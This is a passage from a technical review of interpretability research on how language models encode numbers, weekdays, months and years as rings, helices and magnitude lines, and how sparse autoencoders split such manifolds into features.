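The first two codes treat the units digit alike but the tens digit differently. A whole number's position on a ring with period 2, 5 or 10 depends only on its last digit, so 47 and 57 share a position on three of the four rings. On a ring for the tens digit, 49 is in the same place as 40, a tenth of a turn from 50. On a ring with period 100, 49 is only a hundredth of a turn from 50.

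### Evidence for separate digits

Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, as if a single digit had gone wrong. They also asked it to compare numbers that differed in only one digit. It was wrong for 6% of the pairs that differed in the units, 3% of those that differed in the tens and 8% of those that differed in the hundreds. If the model compared positions on a line of magnitude, the hundreds should have been the easiest, because those pairs are the furthest apart.

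They then fed each number up to 2,000 to the model on its own and trained a circular probe for each digit to map the activation to the cosine and sine of the digit's angle. On 200 unseen numbers, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. In most other bases, the figure was at most about 20%. The Llama result is more surprising because Mistral receives each digit as a separate token and Llama doesn't.

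A probe that read the whole value from a single ring identified fewer than 1% of the numbers. This is weaker evidence against a magnitude code than it seems, because the test is much stricter than the one for digits. The probe has to be accurate to within 0.09 degrees to pick out one of 2,000 positions on a ring, but only to within 18 degrees to pick out a digit. A probe with a typical error of 1% of the range would nearly always miss the exact number and still have an R² above 0.99.

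Finally, Levy and Geva rotated the representation of one digit by half a circle at layer 3 of Llama 3 8B, which should add 5 to the digit, modulo 10. In the prompt "375 + 0 =", for example, rotating the tens digit should change the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and about half of its answers were close. A comparable change along a straight line succeeded less than 1% of the time. The model therefore makes some use of the digit rings, but the low success rate means it may also use other codes. Levy and Geva accept that an activation may contain several redundant codes.

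### A helix for addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers between 0 and 99, each of which is a single token in all three models. They broke GPT-J's activations for whole numbers up to 360 into waves. The strongest short-period waves had periods of 2, 5 and 10, which Zhou and colleagues had reported in 2024. The period-2 wave appeared with 360 numbers but not with 361, so the wave analysis was only a rough guide. The first principal component was nearly linear from 0 to 99, but over the longer range it had a sharp break at 100.

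They combined the waves and the line in one formula:

x(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The list contains nine functions of the number a. Regression finds the matrix C, which gives each function a direction in the activation. With only one period, the shape would be an ordinary helix. The list includes the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

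Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use this helix. In a sum such as 12 + 30, they replaced the activation at the first number with the helix's fitted activation for 47 and measured how much the model's score for "77" rose. They compared the helix with the real activation for 47, its first nine principal components, the rings without the line, and a nine-term polynomial, which gives a smooth curve without fast waves. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the largest rise from the real activation, for addition and five other tasks.

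| Task | Helix | Rings only | Polynomial | Nine components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding b | 86% | 82% | 37% | 74% |
| Subtracting 23 | 95% | 88% | 39% | 83% |
| Multiplying by 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 62% | 85% |
| Dividing by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 83% | 96% |
| Remainder after dividing by 2 | 113% | 114% | 90% | 102% |
| Solving x − a = 0 for x | 68% | 65% | 44% | 71% |

For addition and subtraction, the helix performs nearly as well as the real activation, while the polynomial does less than half as well. This is the most direct evidence that representing magnitude as a smooth line isn't enough for exact arithmetic. For division by 5, where the last digit matters less, the polynomial matches the helix. The principal components beat the helix on three of the tasks, so Kantamneni and Tegmark think the activations contain further structure. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order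 had no useful effect, which shows that the helix's nine functions can't fit arbitrary data.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method of addition the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into scores for the possible answers. Adding numbers on a ring means adding their angles. With period 10, 47 is at 252° and 38 is at 288°. They add up to 540°, the same position as 180°, which stands for the 5 in 85. At some layers, the nine functions of the sum reproduced the last token's effect better than 27 principal components did. However, they couldn't find the step where the model combines the angles, and the evidence is weaker for Llama, which may also use other methods.

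GPT-J also represents numbers along a straight line, but the line is too imprecise for reliable addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted such a line with an R² of 0.997 and used it to add. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, against more than 80% for GPT-J. On numbers from 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6. Adding two such readings raises the error to about 2.2, so the total rounds to the correct whole number less than a fifth of the time. Rings make the last digit much more robust. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is off by exactly 10 in 74% of cases, so the last digit is right.

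Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether the shape is continuous. They fitted a helix with period 100 to all the numbers that don't end in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on into the same space. Each landed roughly where it should. For example, 93 landed between 89 and 95. But a digit code could produce this result too. If the fit captured only the 9 in 93, the number would land near the average of the other nineties, which is 94.7.

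### Waves without readable digits

Fast waves alone are weak evidence that a model encodes a number's digits. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word vectors, and even in a list of how often each number occurs in text. They then trained several networks on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its input vector. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored at chance, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

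A peak measures how far apart the averages for the ten last digits are. A probe also requires numbers with the same last digit to be close together. If 7, 17, 27 and other numbers ending in 7 are scattered more widely than the gaps between the averages, the peak remains but the probe fails.

Fu and colleagues also replaced every number in the training text with a random one, while preserving how often each number appeared overall. The peaks remained but the probe's accuracy fell to chance, so these frequencies are enough to produce peaks, but digits are readable only if numbers appear in meaningful contexts. A network can also learn these periods from arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition, the useful periods were 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. Kantamneni and Tegmark inserted the fitted shape into the model and measured its effect, so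 their conclusions are better supported than those of a purely spectral study.

A probe built from many waves can recover a number's exact value, which Levy and Geva couldn't do with a single ring. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, tested such probes on numbers from 0 to 999 in ordinary text, such as recipes and medical records. In six models, the probes identified more than 90% of unseen numbers at most layers. This result doesn't favour the helix over separate digits, because any pattern of digits in this range is also a sum of waves.

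Larger numbers take up several tokens, and much of the information ends up at the last one. Štefánik and colleagues used the last token's activation in a small Llama model to recover the group of digits just before it with 99% accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens.

### A compressed line of magnitude

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for a line in the models' activations along which larger numbers are closer together. They took groups of numbers around powers of ten and projected their activations onto the first principal component. In Llama-2-7B, the numbers' positions on this component had a rank correlation of 0.97 with their size. The gaps between groups shrank slightly from one power of ten to the next, so the spacing was more compressed than on a logarithmic scale, where the gaps would be equal.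 In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was only 0.41.

Much of the order could come from the length of the numbers. Sorting numbers only by length, with four equally common lengths, would also give a correlation of about 0.97. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random strings of letters with matching lengths. The correlation for these strings was 0.45 in Llama-2-7B but 0.89 in Mistral-7B, where length could account for most of the result.

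Cacioli compared magnitude with number of digits, using 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. At the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, differences on a logarithmic scale explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distances between activations, while ordinary differences explained 14% to 32%. Logarithmic size also explained more of the variation than the number of digits did (55% to 63%, against 8% to 15%). This is good evidence for compression, but it hardly tests the digit code, because every number above 10 in the set except 15 ends in 0.

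The line is also too coarse for exact comparisons. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes to predict the logarithms of numbers, including some in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10². In Mistral-7B, R² was above 0.998 on a fixed set of artificial questions but 0.51 on scientific papers, where the typical error was 19%. Even on the artificial questions, the predictions couldn't show which of two numbers was larger when they differed by less than about 15%. A probe trained on ordinary decimals also did much worse on scientific notation, so the two notations don't fully share a line.

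The number line has larger gaps where numbers gain a digit. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) found that in six models the step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as large as the average step nearby, while steps around 15 were normal. There was a similar gap at 100, as in GPT-J. An extra token can't be the whole cause, because Llama 3 uses one token each for 9 and 10. But going from 99 to 100 changes every digit as well as the length. Measuring the step from 199 to 200, which changes every digit but not the length, would help separate the effect of length from the effect of changing digits.

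### Brackets, tables, indentation and numbers

Bassi and Tomar provide the main evidence that number size lacks a clean curve. They tested two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B on indentation in code, bracket depth in code and artificial sequences, rows and columns in artificial tables, and numbers in web text. For each quantity, they counted the components that hold 90% of the variance among centroids. In the Gemma models, they also examined the 20 SAE features that varied most with the quantity. A feature is monotonic if its level only rises or only falls as the quantity increases.

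| Quantity | Probe score on held-out data | Components needed | Monotonic features out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth (0–10) | 53–57% correct | 1 | 4–5 |
| Table column (0–8) | 98–99.6% correct | 1 | not reported |
| Indentation (0–5) | 94–95% correct | 2–3 | 4 |
| Table row (0–14) | 75–82% correct | 1–4 | 1–2 |
| Number size (0–8) | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 | 0 |

The tuning curves for number size were erratic, which counts against an ordered curve. The attention heads in Qwen3-4B gave a similar result. The heads that most rearranged the centroids for indentation kept them in order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.77, but for number size the correlation was at most 0.23. The lack of monotonic features for number size means little by itself, because each narrow feature on a perfectly tiled curve rises and then falls.

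Bassi and Tomar suggest that models form clean curves when the value follows directly from the token, and messier ones when they have to combine information from several positions or extract meaning. This explanation doesn't fit the tasks well. An opening bracket can occur at any depth, and the mark that separates table columns is the same in every column, so the model has to count in both cases. Haiku's character count also depends on all the earlier tokens in the line, yet it has one of the clearest curves known. Conversely, a token such as "47" fully determines its value, yet GPT-J represents it on a helix with several periods. Even in Bassi and Tomar's own data, indentation and table rows come close to a single component in Qwen3-4B's middle layers.

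The evidence for the clean cases is also weaker than it first appears. The bracket probes were at least 99% correct on their training data but only 53% to 57% correct on held-out data, which indicates heavy overfitting, though guessing would give only 9%. Bassi and Tomar think the probes learned which bracket characters tend to occur at which depth. In Gemma-2-2B, the single component reflects little more than the difference between depth 0 and all other depths. The evidence for table columns is stronger because those probes work on held-out data, but the tables are artificial.

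The main problem for numbers is that Bassi and Tomar labelled each one with its logarithm rounded down, so 10 and 99 share a label while 99 and 100 don't. The centroid for label 1 averages all the two-digit numbers in the sample, which largely cancels any ring for the last digit and hides any order between 10 and 99. Topic may also separate the centroids, since many four-digit numbers in web text are probably years. In addition, Gemma and Qwen read one digit at a time, so at the "4" in 4721 the input doesn't yet show how long the number will be. The four or five components therefore show that the centroids for powers of ten don't form a simple line, but they can't show whether individual numbers lie on a helix, on digit rings or on neither.

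### No manifold or several at once

The evidence favours several overlapping structures. In Llama 3 8B, digits can be read from the activations and affect the model's answers, and distances between activations for round numbers follow a logarithmic scale. In GPT-J, fast rings matter most for addition, while a smooth curve works as well as the helix for rough division. Numbers are fragmented in the sense defined above, but the pieces are orderly. It is still unclear whether magnitude has its own curve, because digits can produce the same pattern. For example, 47 is 40 + 7, so adding a part for the tens to a part for the units gives a straight line of values.

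Comparing the change in activation from 47 to 48 with the change from 97 to 98 would distinguish the codes. If the model encodes each digit separately, the two changes are identical. On a ring with period 100, they point in opposite directions, because 47 and 97 are half a turn apart. On a logarithmic line, the second change is about half as long as the first. Different directions in the activation could show all three patterns at once, which would be strong evidence for superposed codes. If the two changes had nothing in common, the model's representation of numbers would be closer to a list of separate entries for each token.

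This test needs a centroid for each number, averaged over many ordinary sentences, and it should include held-out numbers and steps such as 199 to 200. Steering could then test each part separately. Rotating the last-digit ring by a tenth of a circle should make the model answer "47 + 0 =" with 48, and shifting only the magnitude should change rough comparisons without changing the digits.

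## Whether many narrow features cover these structures

Models seem to combine several codes for a written number in one activation, and an SAE has to separate these codes without being given their shapes. For Haiku's character count, ten narrow features were spread neatly along one curve. Bassi and Tomar also found orderly features for bracket depth, but only erratic ones for the size of numbers. How an SAE divides up a manifold depends on both the model's activations and how the SAE is trained.

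### Three ways to cover a circle

Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small group of features spans the space that contains the manifold, and the same group is active at every point. In shattering, separate features cover separate stretches and are rarely active together. In dilution, many redundant features overlap on every stretch, and no small group can rebuild the whole shape. Bhalla and colleagues count both shattering and dilution as tiling.

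The table applies these definitions to a circle of radius 1, with positions given as angles.

| Arrangement | Features | Active at 40° | Which features are active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 2, pointing to 0° and 90° | Both, at levels 0.77 and 0.64 | Both, at nearly every point |
| Shattering | 12, each covering 30° | 1, pointing to 45° | None |
| Dilution | 36, one every 10°, each active up to 45° either side | 9, pointing to 0°, 10° and so on up to 80° | Only those close together |

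Shattering needs the fewest active features but is inexact. The reconstruction is off by 0.09 at 40° and by 0.26 at the edge of a stretch. Dilution uses more features than necessary, because two features, one on either side of 40°, could rebuild the point exactly.

Two features along the axes can't strictly capture a circle centred on zero, because an SAE's levels can't be negative. The point at 220°, for example, would need levels of −0.77 and −0.64. The SAE therefore needs at least three directions, or four if they point both ways along each axis. A circle that lies away from zero avoids this problem, because three features that enclose it like the corners of a triangle can reach every point with positive levels.

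Bhalla and colleagues also prove a theorem about capture. Suppose a manifold lies in a flat space of k dimensions. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The dictionary contains k directions that together span exactly this space.
2. The cosine similarity between any two directions in the whole dictionary, ignoring its sign, is below 1/(2k − 1).
3. The SAE rebuilds every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ.

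An idealised method of choosing features from this dictionary can then rebuild the manifold from those k features alone, with an error proportional to λ.

The limit on similarity is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve that bends through six dimensions. Real dictionaries exceed both limits. In the Mistral SAE that Engels and colleagues searched, thousands of features had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The theorem also assumes that the dictionary contains the right directions. The idealised method selects features one at a time and can give them negative levels, whereas an SAE computes all its levels in one step. The theorem therefore describes what a good dictionary would make possible, and experiments are needed to find out what training produces.

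### Forty-eight known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations made from known shapes. They made six versions of each of eight kinds of shape (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments) and placed all 48 at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. The team trained SAEs with 512 features on two million of these activations. They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest feature levels for each input and set the rest to zero, and varied k from 3 to 25.

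To score how well the SAEs captured each shape, they selected a few features, about as many as the dimensions the shape bends through, and measured how well those features alone rebuilt the shape's part of each sum. The score peaked when k, the number of active features, was about 4. With fewer active features, the SAEs split the shapes across unrelated groups of features, and with many more, they diluted the shapes.

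However, the peak at 4 can't mean that the features fully capture the shapes. Each shape occupies one to four dimensions, so capturing four at once would take about ten active features. This fits another of the team's results, that patterns of joint activity separated the shapes most clearly when k was between about 8 and 16. The benchmark is also less crowded than a language model. Its 48 shapes need about 126 dimensions, so they could almost fit in the 128 available without sharing any, while a model probably represents far more properties than it has dimensions.

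### Years and weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B

The team then trained SAEs on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens. They used five types (standard, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka), which differ in how they limit and organise the active features. Each dictionary had 32,768 or 65,536 features, which is 8 or 16 times the number of activation dimensions. All types except the standard one were set to use about 64, 128 or 256 features per token. The team analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in new activations, as 16 of the 25 they list do.

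For most quantities, Bhalla and colleagues inserted many values into one sentence, such as "They are 40 years old", and recorded the activation at the last token. They then built up a group of features, adding the most useful one at each step, and measured how much of the variance the group could reconstruct. This amount levelled off only when the group had many more features than the manifold had dimensions. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

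Some of the excess is expected, because non-negative levels can require two features per dimension and choosing the most useful feature at each step doesn't always find the smallest group. The result is also an average over manifolds and types of SAE, so it could hide a quantity that the SAEs capture well. But plots of individual manifolds show fragmentation. A few features rebuild only one patch of the shape, and each further feature adds another nearly straight piece.

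The tuning curves for years show that most of the SAEs have features for the last digit, which become active every ten years, as in 1907, 1917 and 1927. Other features carry information about the decade. The way the tokenizer splits years may explain both patterns. Llama 3.1 splits 1987 into 198 and 7, and the prompt ends with the year, so the recorded activation belongs to the token 7. A feature that is active every ten years may only detect this token, while information about the decade has to come from the token before it.

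A last-digit feature responds alike to 1987 and 1997 but not to 1987 and 1988, so such features don't tile the line of years. They could still tile a ring of last digits, such as the one Levy and Geva found. In that case, the feature for 7 should also respond weakly to 6 and 8.

For weekdays, the team sampled points throughout the space of the first three principal components. They ran each point through the SAE and coloured it by its most active feature. The maps have regions for the different days. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle and standard SAEs divided it along straight boundaries, so the shape of the regions depends partly on the type of SAE. These maps can't show how much the features overlap, because each point shows only the most active one.

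Separate features for the weekdays may also be the right description. Gupta and colleagues found that the same model represents the weekdays as seven separate spokes. If they are right, an SAE with one feature per day reflects the model's divisions and doesn't break up a continuous ring.

### Grouping features by joint activity

If an SAE spreads a quantity over many features, researchers need a way to find the ones that belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped features by direction, which is also how they found the curve of years. They expected an SAE to use many similar features around a ring, because spanning it with only two would require both to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

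This works when the features are close together. On a flat ring, neighbouring features have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 if they are no more than 60° apart, so six evenly spaced features are enough to form a connected chain. It fails for four features that point along the axes, because neighbouring features are then at right angles. It can also fail if each feature has a large component of its own outside the plane of the ring.

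Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which features are active together. They reduced each feature i to a value sᵢ, which is 1 when the feature is active and −1 when it isn't, and fitted an Ising model, originally a model of magnetism:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of features and the second over single features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other features. For example, two temperature features might both be active in weather reports only because each tends to be active alongside a general weather feature. Their coupling would then be zero or close to it.

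Capture should produce mostly positive couplings within a group of features, and shattering mostly negative ones. Dilution produces a mixture, which makes the group harder to find. The method therefore searches for groups with strong couplings of either sign.

The team compared five measures on nine features, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising model's couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, separated the three groups most clearly, unlike similarity of direction. The test was small, used features chosen with the help of labels, and doesn't show that the Ising model improves on the simpler measure. The model's advantage should appear in shattering, where the features of one manifold are almost never active together, so joint activity alone can't link them.

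The team also ran the method without labels on one BatchTopK SAE. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. But Bhalla and colleagues call such recovery unreliable, because many features respond to more than one thing. Features for unrelated alternatives, such as breeds of dog, may also have negative couplings because they exclude one another, so a strongly coupled group could be an unordered list.

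### How many features one manifold can absorb

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a limited number of features to divide among all the properties in the data. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) consider what happens when some of those properties are manifolds. In a toy example, they trained SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle. Larger SAEs tiled the circle more finely, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features.

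In their mathematical model, the i-th most common property occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n features is proportional to n^−β. The model assigns each feature to the manifold where it reduces the total loss most. If β is greater than α, the number of properties that the SAE discovers grows in proportion to N, the size of its dictionary. If β is smaller than α, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large discovers only about five times as many properties.

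A single common manifold can be enough to cause the problem. In one simulation with α = 0.5, an SAE with 100 million features discovered only 3 million properties, because nearly all the other features represented one manifold. A rough calculation gives the same result. Relative to the frequency of the most common property, the nth feature on the manifold reduces the loss by about βn^−(1+β), and discovering the property at rank D reduces it by about D^−(1+α). With β = 0.05, these reductions are equal when the manifold has about 97 million features and the SAE has discovered about 3 million other properties.

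A curve or ring is unlikely to absorb features on this scale. If only one feature is active at a time, the average squared error with n features on a circle is about 3.3/n², so 24 features leave less than 1% of the variance unexplained. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for spheres in six to eight dimensions, where narrow features have far more surface to cover. They are unsure what happens when a curve ripples through many dimensions.

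Variation in strength also seems to prevent runaway tiling. When the points in the toy data varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra features after about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Real rings vary in this way too. The weekday ring in GPT-2, for example, gets wider as its features become more active. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling, but it doesn't fit very well with Bhalla and colleagues' results for Llama, where covering the manifolds took many more features than they had dimensions.

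Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of runaway tiling in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 models. Very fine tiling should produce neighbouring features with almost identical directions. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE the team examined closely, all these neighbours were dead, never active in over 250 million tokens. Many of the live features responded to single digits or letters. A flat ring would need at least 26 evenly spaced features to reach 0.97, so this check could miss moderate tiling. The team leaves open whether runaway tiling happens in practice.

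For Haiku's character count, Gurnee and colleagues show more directly that larger dictionaries don't keep dividing the curve into finer stretches. They trained dictionaries of different sizes, and the features had very similar tuning curves in each, including the gradual widening at higher counts. Some features did split in another way. Three covered the same range, from about 20 to 45 characters, but one responded at every line width, another mainly in wide text, and the third mainly near the end of the line.

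### Whether the tiles belong to the model

An SAE can produce narrow features from data that contain none. The points in Michaud and colleagues' toy example lie on a circle with no divisions, so the tiles come entirely from the SAE. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) describes the same effect in a different kind of network, whose outputs can't be negative and must preserve the similarity between inputs. For points on a circle, the best solution is a set of overlapping units, each active over its own stretch. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) confirms this in simulations with synthetic rings.

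*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses block-sparse featurizers, which replace each direction in the dictionary with a small block of directions, so that one block could hold a whole ring. Jerpelea (2026) found in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* that these featurizers still tile manifolds.

If the tiles were part of the model, SAEs trained from different random starting points should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that only 30% of the features in one large SAE for Llama 3 8B were shared across different starts. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, where Engels and colleagues found the rings of weekdays and months. About half of the features had a close match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while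 about 10% had a close match in at most 5% of them.

The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but the subspaces they spanned did, so the features were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 properties had independent directions and another 20 shared a plane. The SAEs recovered the independent directions almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. An SAE can therefore find the right plane but divide it differently in each run. This may not be what usually happens in GPT-2, where unstable features responded mostly to rare fragments of words and punctuation and had little effect on predictions.

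Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that features with many close neighbours are more likely to recur than isolated ones. Tiles often have close neighbours, so this result would seem to favour them, but crowding also makes a match easier to find. If two SAEs each tile a flat ring with a feature every 30°, every feature in one is within 15° of a feature in the other, a cosine similarity of at least 0.97. Gerasimov and colleagues counted any similarity of 0.7 or more as a match, so all the tiles would count as stable even if their boundaries differed between the two SAEs.

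Bhalla and colleagues compared whole SAEs without matching features one by one. The directions in different SAEs agreed only weakly, but their activity agreed strongly when the inputs came from a single manifold. This suggests that the shape belongs to the model, while how it is divided depends largely on the SAE. The character count seems to be an exception. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line acts as a fixed point from which the tiles develop. A continuous ring of hues has no such starting point, although common colour names might provide fixed points.

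Neurons are better evidence of narrow units in the model itself, because researchers can measure them directly, without a dictionary. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, recorded MLP neurons in 17 models while varying a number in the text. When they ranked the neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only ones whose activity rose or fell steadily. With a quadratic fit, which also allows a peak in the middle, they found hundreds to thousands of neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves in each model. These neurons were common among the 30 best in Llama, Phi and Mistral models but rare or absent among the 30 best in Qwen.

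Models therefore have neurons that respond most strongly to middle values, even without an SAE. But a quadratic fit detects broad humps as well as narrow peaks, so some of these neurons may respond to a wide range of values. The result also doesn't show that the SAE features for years or colours match individual neurons. The activation of the space and time neurons that Gurnee and Tegmark found varies with location or date over a wide range, so those neurons aren't narrow.

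### Telling tiles from a list of tokens

Seven features that detect the words "Monday" to "Sunday" would cover the weekday ring and exclude one another, as in shattering. Three tests can distinguish tiles from a list of this kind:

1. Overlapping tuning curves: neighbouring features are both active near the border between them, and each gets weaker as the value moves away from its peak.
2. Unseen values: a feature responds appropriately to values that researchers did not use to select it, including values between the named ones. A feature selected for its response to 60 and 64 degrees should also respond to 62.
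3. Other ways of writing the value: a feature responds to "Mon", "lundi" or "the day after Sunday" as well as to "Monday".

No single test is enough. Features for "warm" and "hot" could overlap simply because people use both words for the same weather. A token detector could respond to an unseen value because it shares a token with a familiar one, as 1987 shares one with 1997 in Llama. A feature that responds to both "Monday" and "lundi" passes the third test, but it could still be one of seven separate features, one for each day. The table summarises the published evidence for four quantities.

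| Quantity | Overlapping tuning curves | Unseen values | Other ways of writing the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | Unclear; the maps show only the strongest feature | Not tested | Partial evidence from five languages |
| Years | Yes, but some features repeat every ten years | Not tested | Not tested |
| Colours | Mixed responses across hues | Not tested | Not tested |
| Temperature | Not reported | Not tested | Not tested |

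The evidence for weekdays comes from Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, then analysed them with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the output of MLP layers. In the middle layers, texts with the same meaning tended to activate shared groups of features in all five languages. One of their examples was the sequence "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday". Features therefore needn't depend on the English words, but the shared features in this example may represent lists of weekdays in general rather than individual days.

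Bhalla and colleagues could run the second test on weekdays with their existing 420 prompts, which combine the seven days with different times. If the features tile a continuous ring, the Tuesday feature should begin to respond to prompts set late on Monday, but if the model has a separate direction for each day, the feature should respond only to prompts that contain the word "Tuesday".

The other two properties are worth testing in features for years. Researchers could select features using only even years and check their response to odd ones, which would also expose any last-digit features. They could write "nineteen eighty-seven" in place of "1987", which would remove the final token 7. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test for numbers, comparing each neuron's responses to numerals such as "17" and words such as "seventeen". In Llama, Phi and Mistral models, neurons with bell-shaped tuning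 curves had an average correlation between the two formats of 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for randomly chosen neurons. The match was better than chance but far from complete, and it was weaker in Qwen.

The colour prompts all end in the word "color" rather than the colour code, and the activation is recorded at that word, so the features can't simply be detectors for the last token. But like the colour surface, they could reflect likely answers such as "blue" and "green" instead of the hue. Putting the same colour code in a line of a web page's source, where no colour name follows, would help show which they reflect. Colour names and RGB values could then be used as other ways of writing the same hue.

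Temperature allows the clearest test. The prompt was "Today it's 68 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and the activation comes from the word "outside", so any information about the number has to come from earlier in the sentence. The same temperature in Celsius is 20 degrees, which shares no digits with 68. A feature that covers part of a temperature scale should respond to both, while a feature that tracks the written number should respond to 68 in either unit, even though 68 degrees Celsius is hotter than any weather on Earth.

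## Whether the model computes with the geometry it holds

A model can represent the months as a ring and still work out "six months after August" without going round it. Evidence about such a shape can support three different claims:

1. Presence: the activations form the shape.
2. Influence: changing an activation's position on the shape changes the output.
3. Use: the model calculates by moving along the shape, so that adding two months means moving two steps.

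Most of the interventions so far show that the geometry influences the model's answers. Modell steered release years along a curve, Wurgaft and colleagues did the same with weekdays, and in both cases the model's answers changed accordingly. But the researchers made these movements, and the model may never make them itself.

A model can have the shape without being able to do the calculation. GPT-2 represents weekdays and months as rings, but Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 8 of 49 weekday sums and 10 of 144 month sums correctly, about as many as it would get by guessing. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) reports that in OLMo-2-7B, the geometry of numbers and months forms long before the model can step through them.

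Probes can detect information that a model doesn't use, and can miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens for the objects, but swapping those tokens' activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swaps changed the answer although probes could read little. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read the depth, the distance and the most recent unclosed bracket in a sequence of brackets. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect, but performance collapsed when the researchers blocked attention to the most recent unclosed bracket.

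### Two ways to get from August to February

If the months sit on a ring at 30° intervals, with January at 30° and December at 360°, then August is at 240°. Adding six months moves 180° around the ring to 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or February.

The model could instead treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 into February. Both methods give the right answer, but they predict different things about the steps in between:

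- A ring has no beginning, so a rotation past December should be no harder than any other. With addition, such questions need an extra conversion.
- "One month after January" and "six months after August" lead to the same point on the ring. With addition, the intermediate results are 2 and 14.
- With addition, the model should reach the same intermediate result for "six months after August" as for "6 + 8 =".

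Rotation was a natural guess, because small transformers trained only on addition with wrap-around do calculate with rings.

### Swapping one weekday for another

Engels and colleagues found the first evidence that a ring affects a language model's answers. They used prompts of the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" and similar prompts for months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly.

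The team trained a probe to map the first five principal components of the activation at the named day to a circle. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. They then compared the model's scores for the old and new answers.

In the early layers, this swap worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a real prompt about the new day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score averaged 2.58 higher than the old one's, typically making the new answer about 13 times as probable as the old one. With the plane the team had found by clustering SAE features, the difference was 2.01, or about 7 times as probable. The effect dropped off at layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt.

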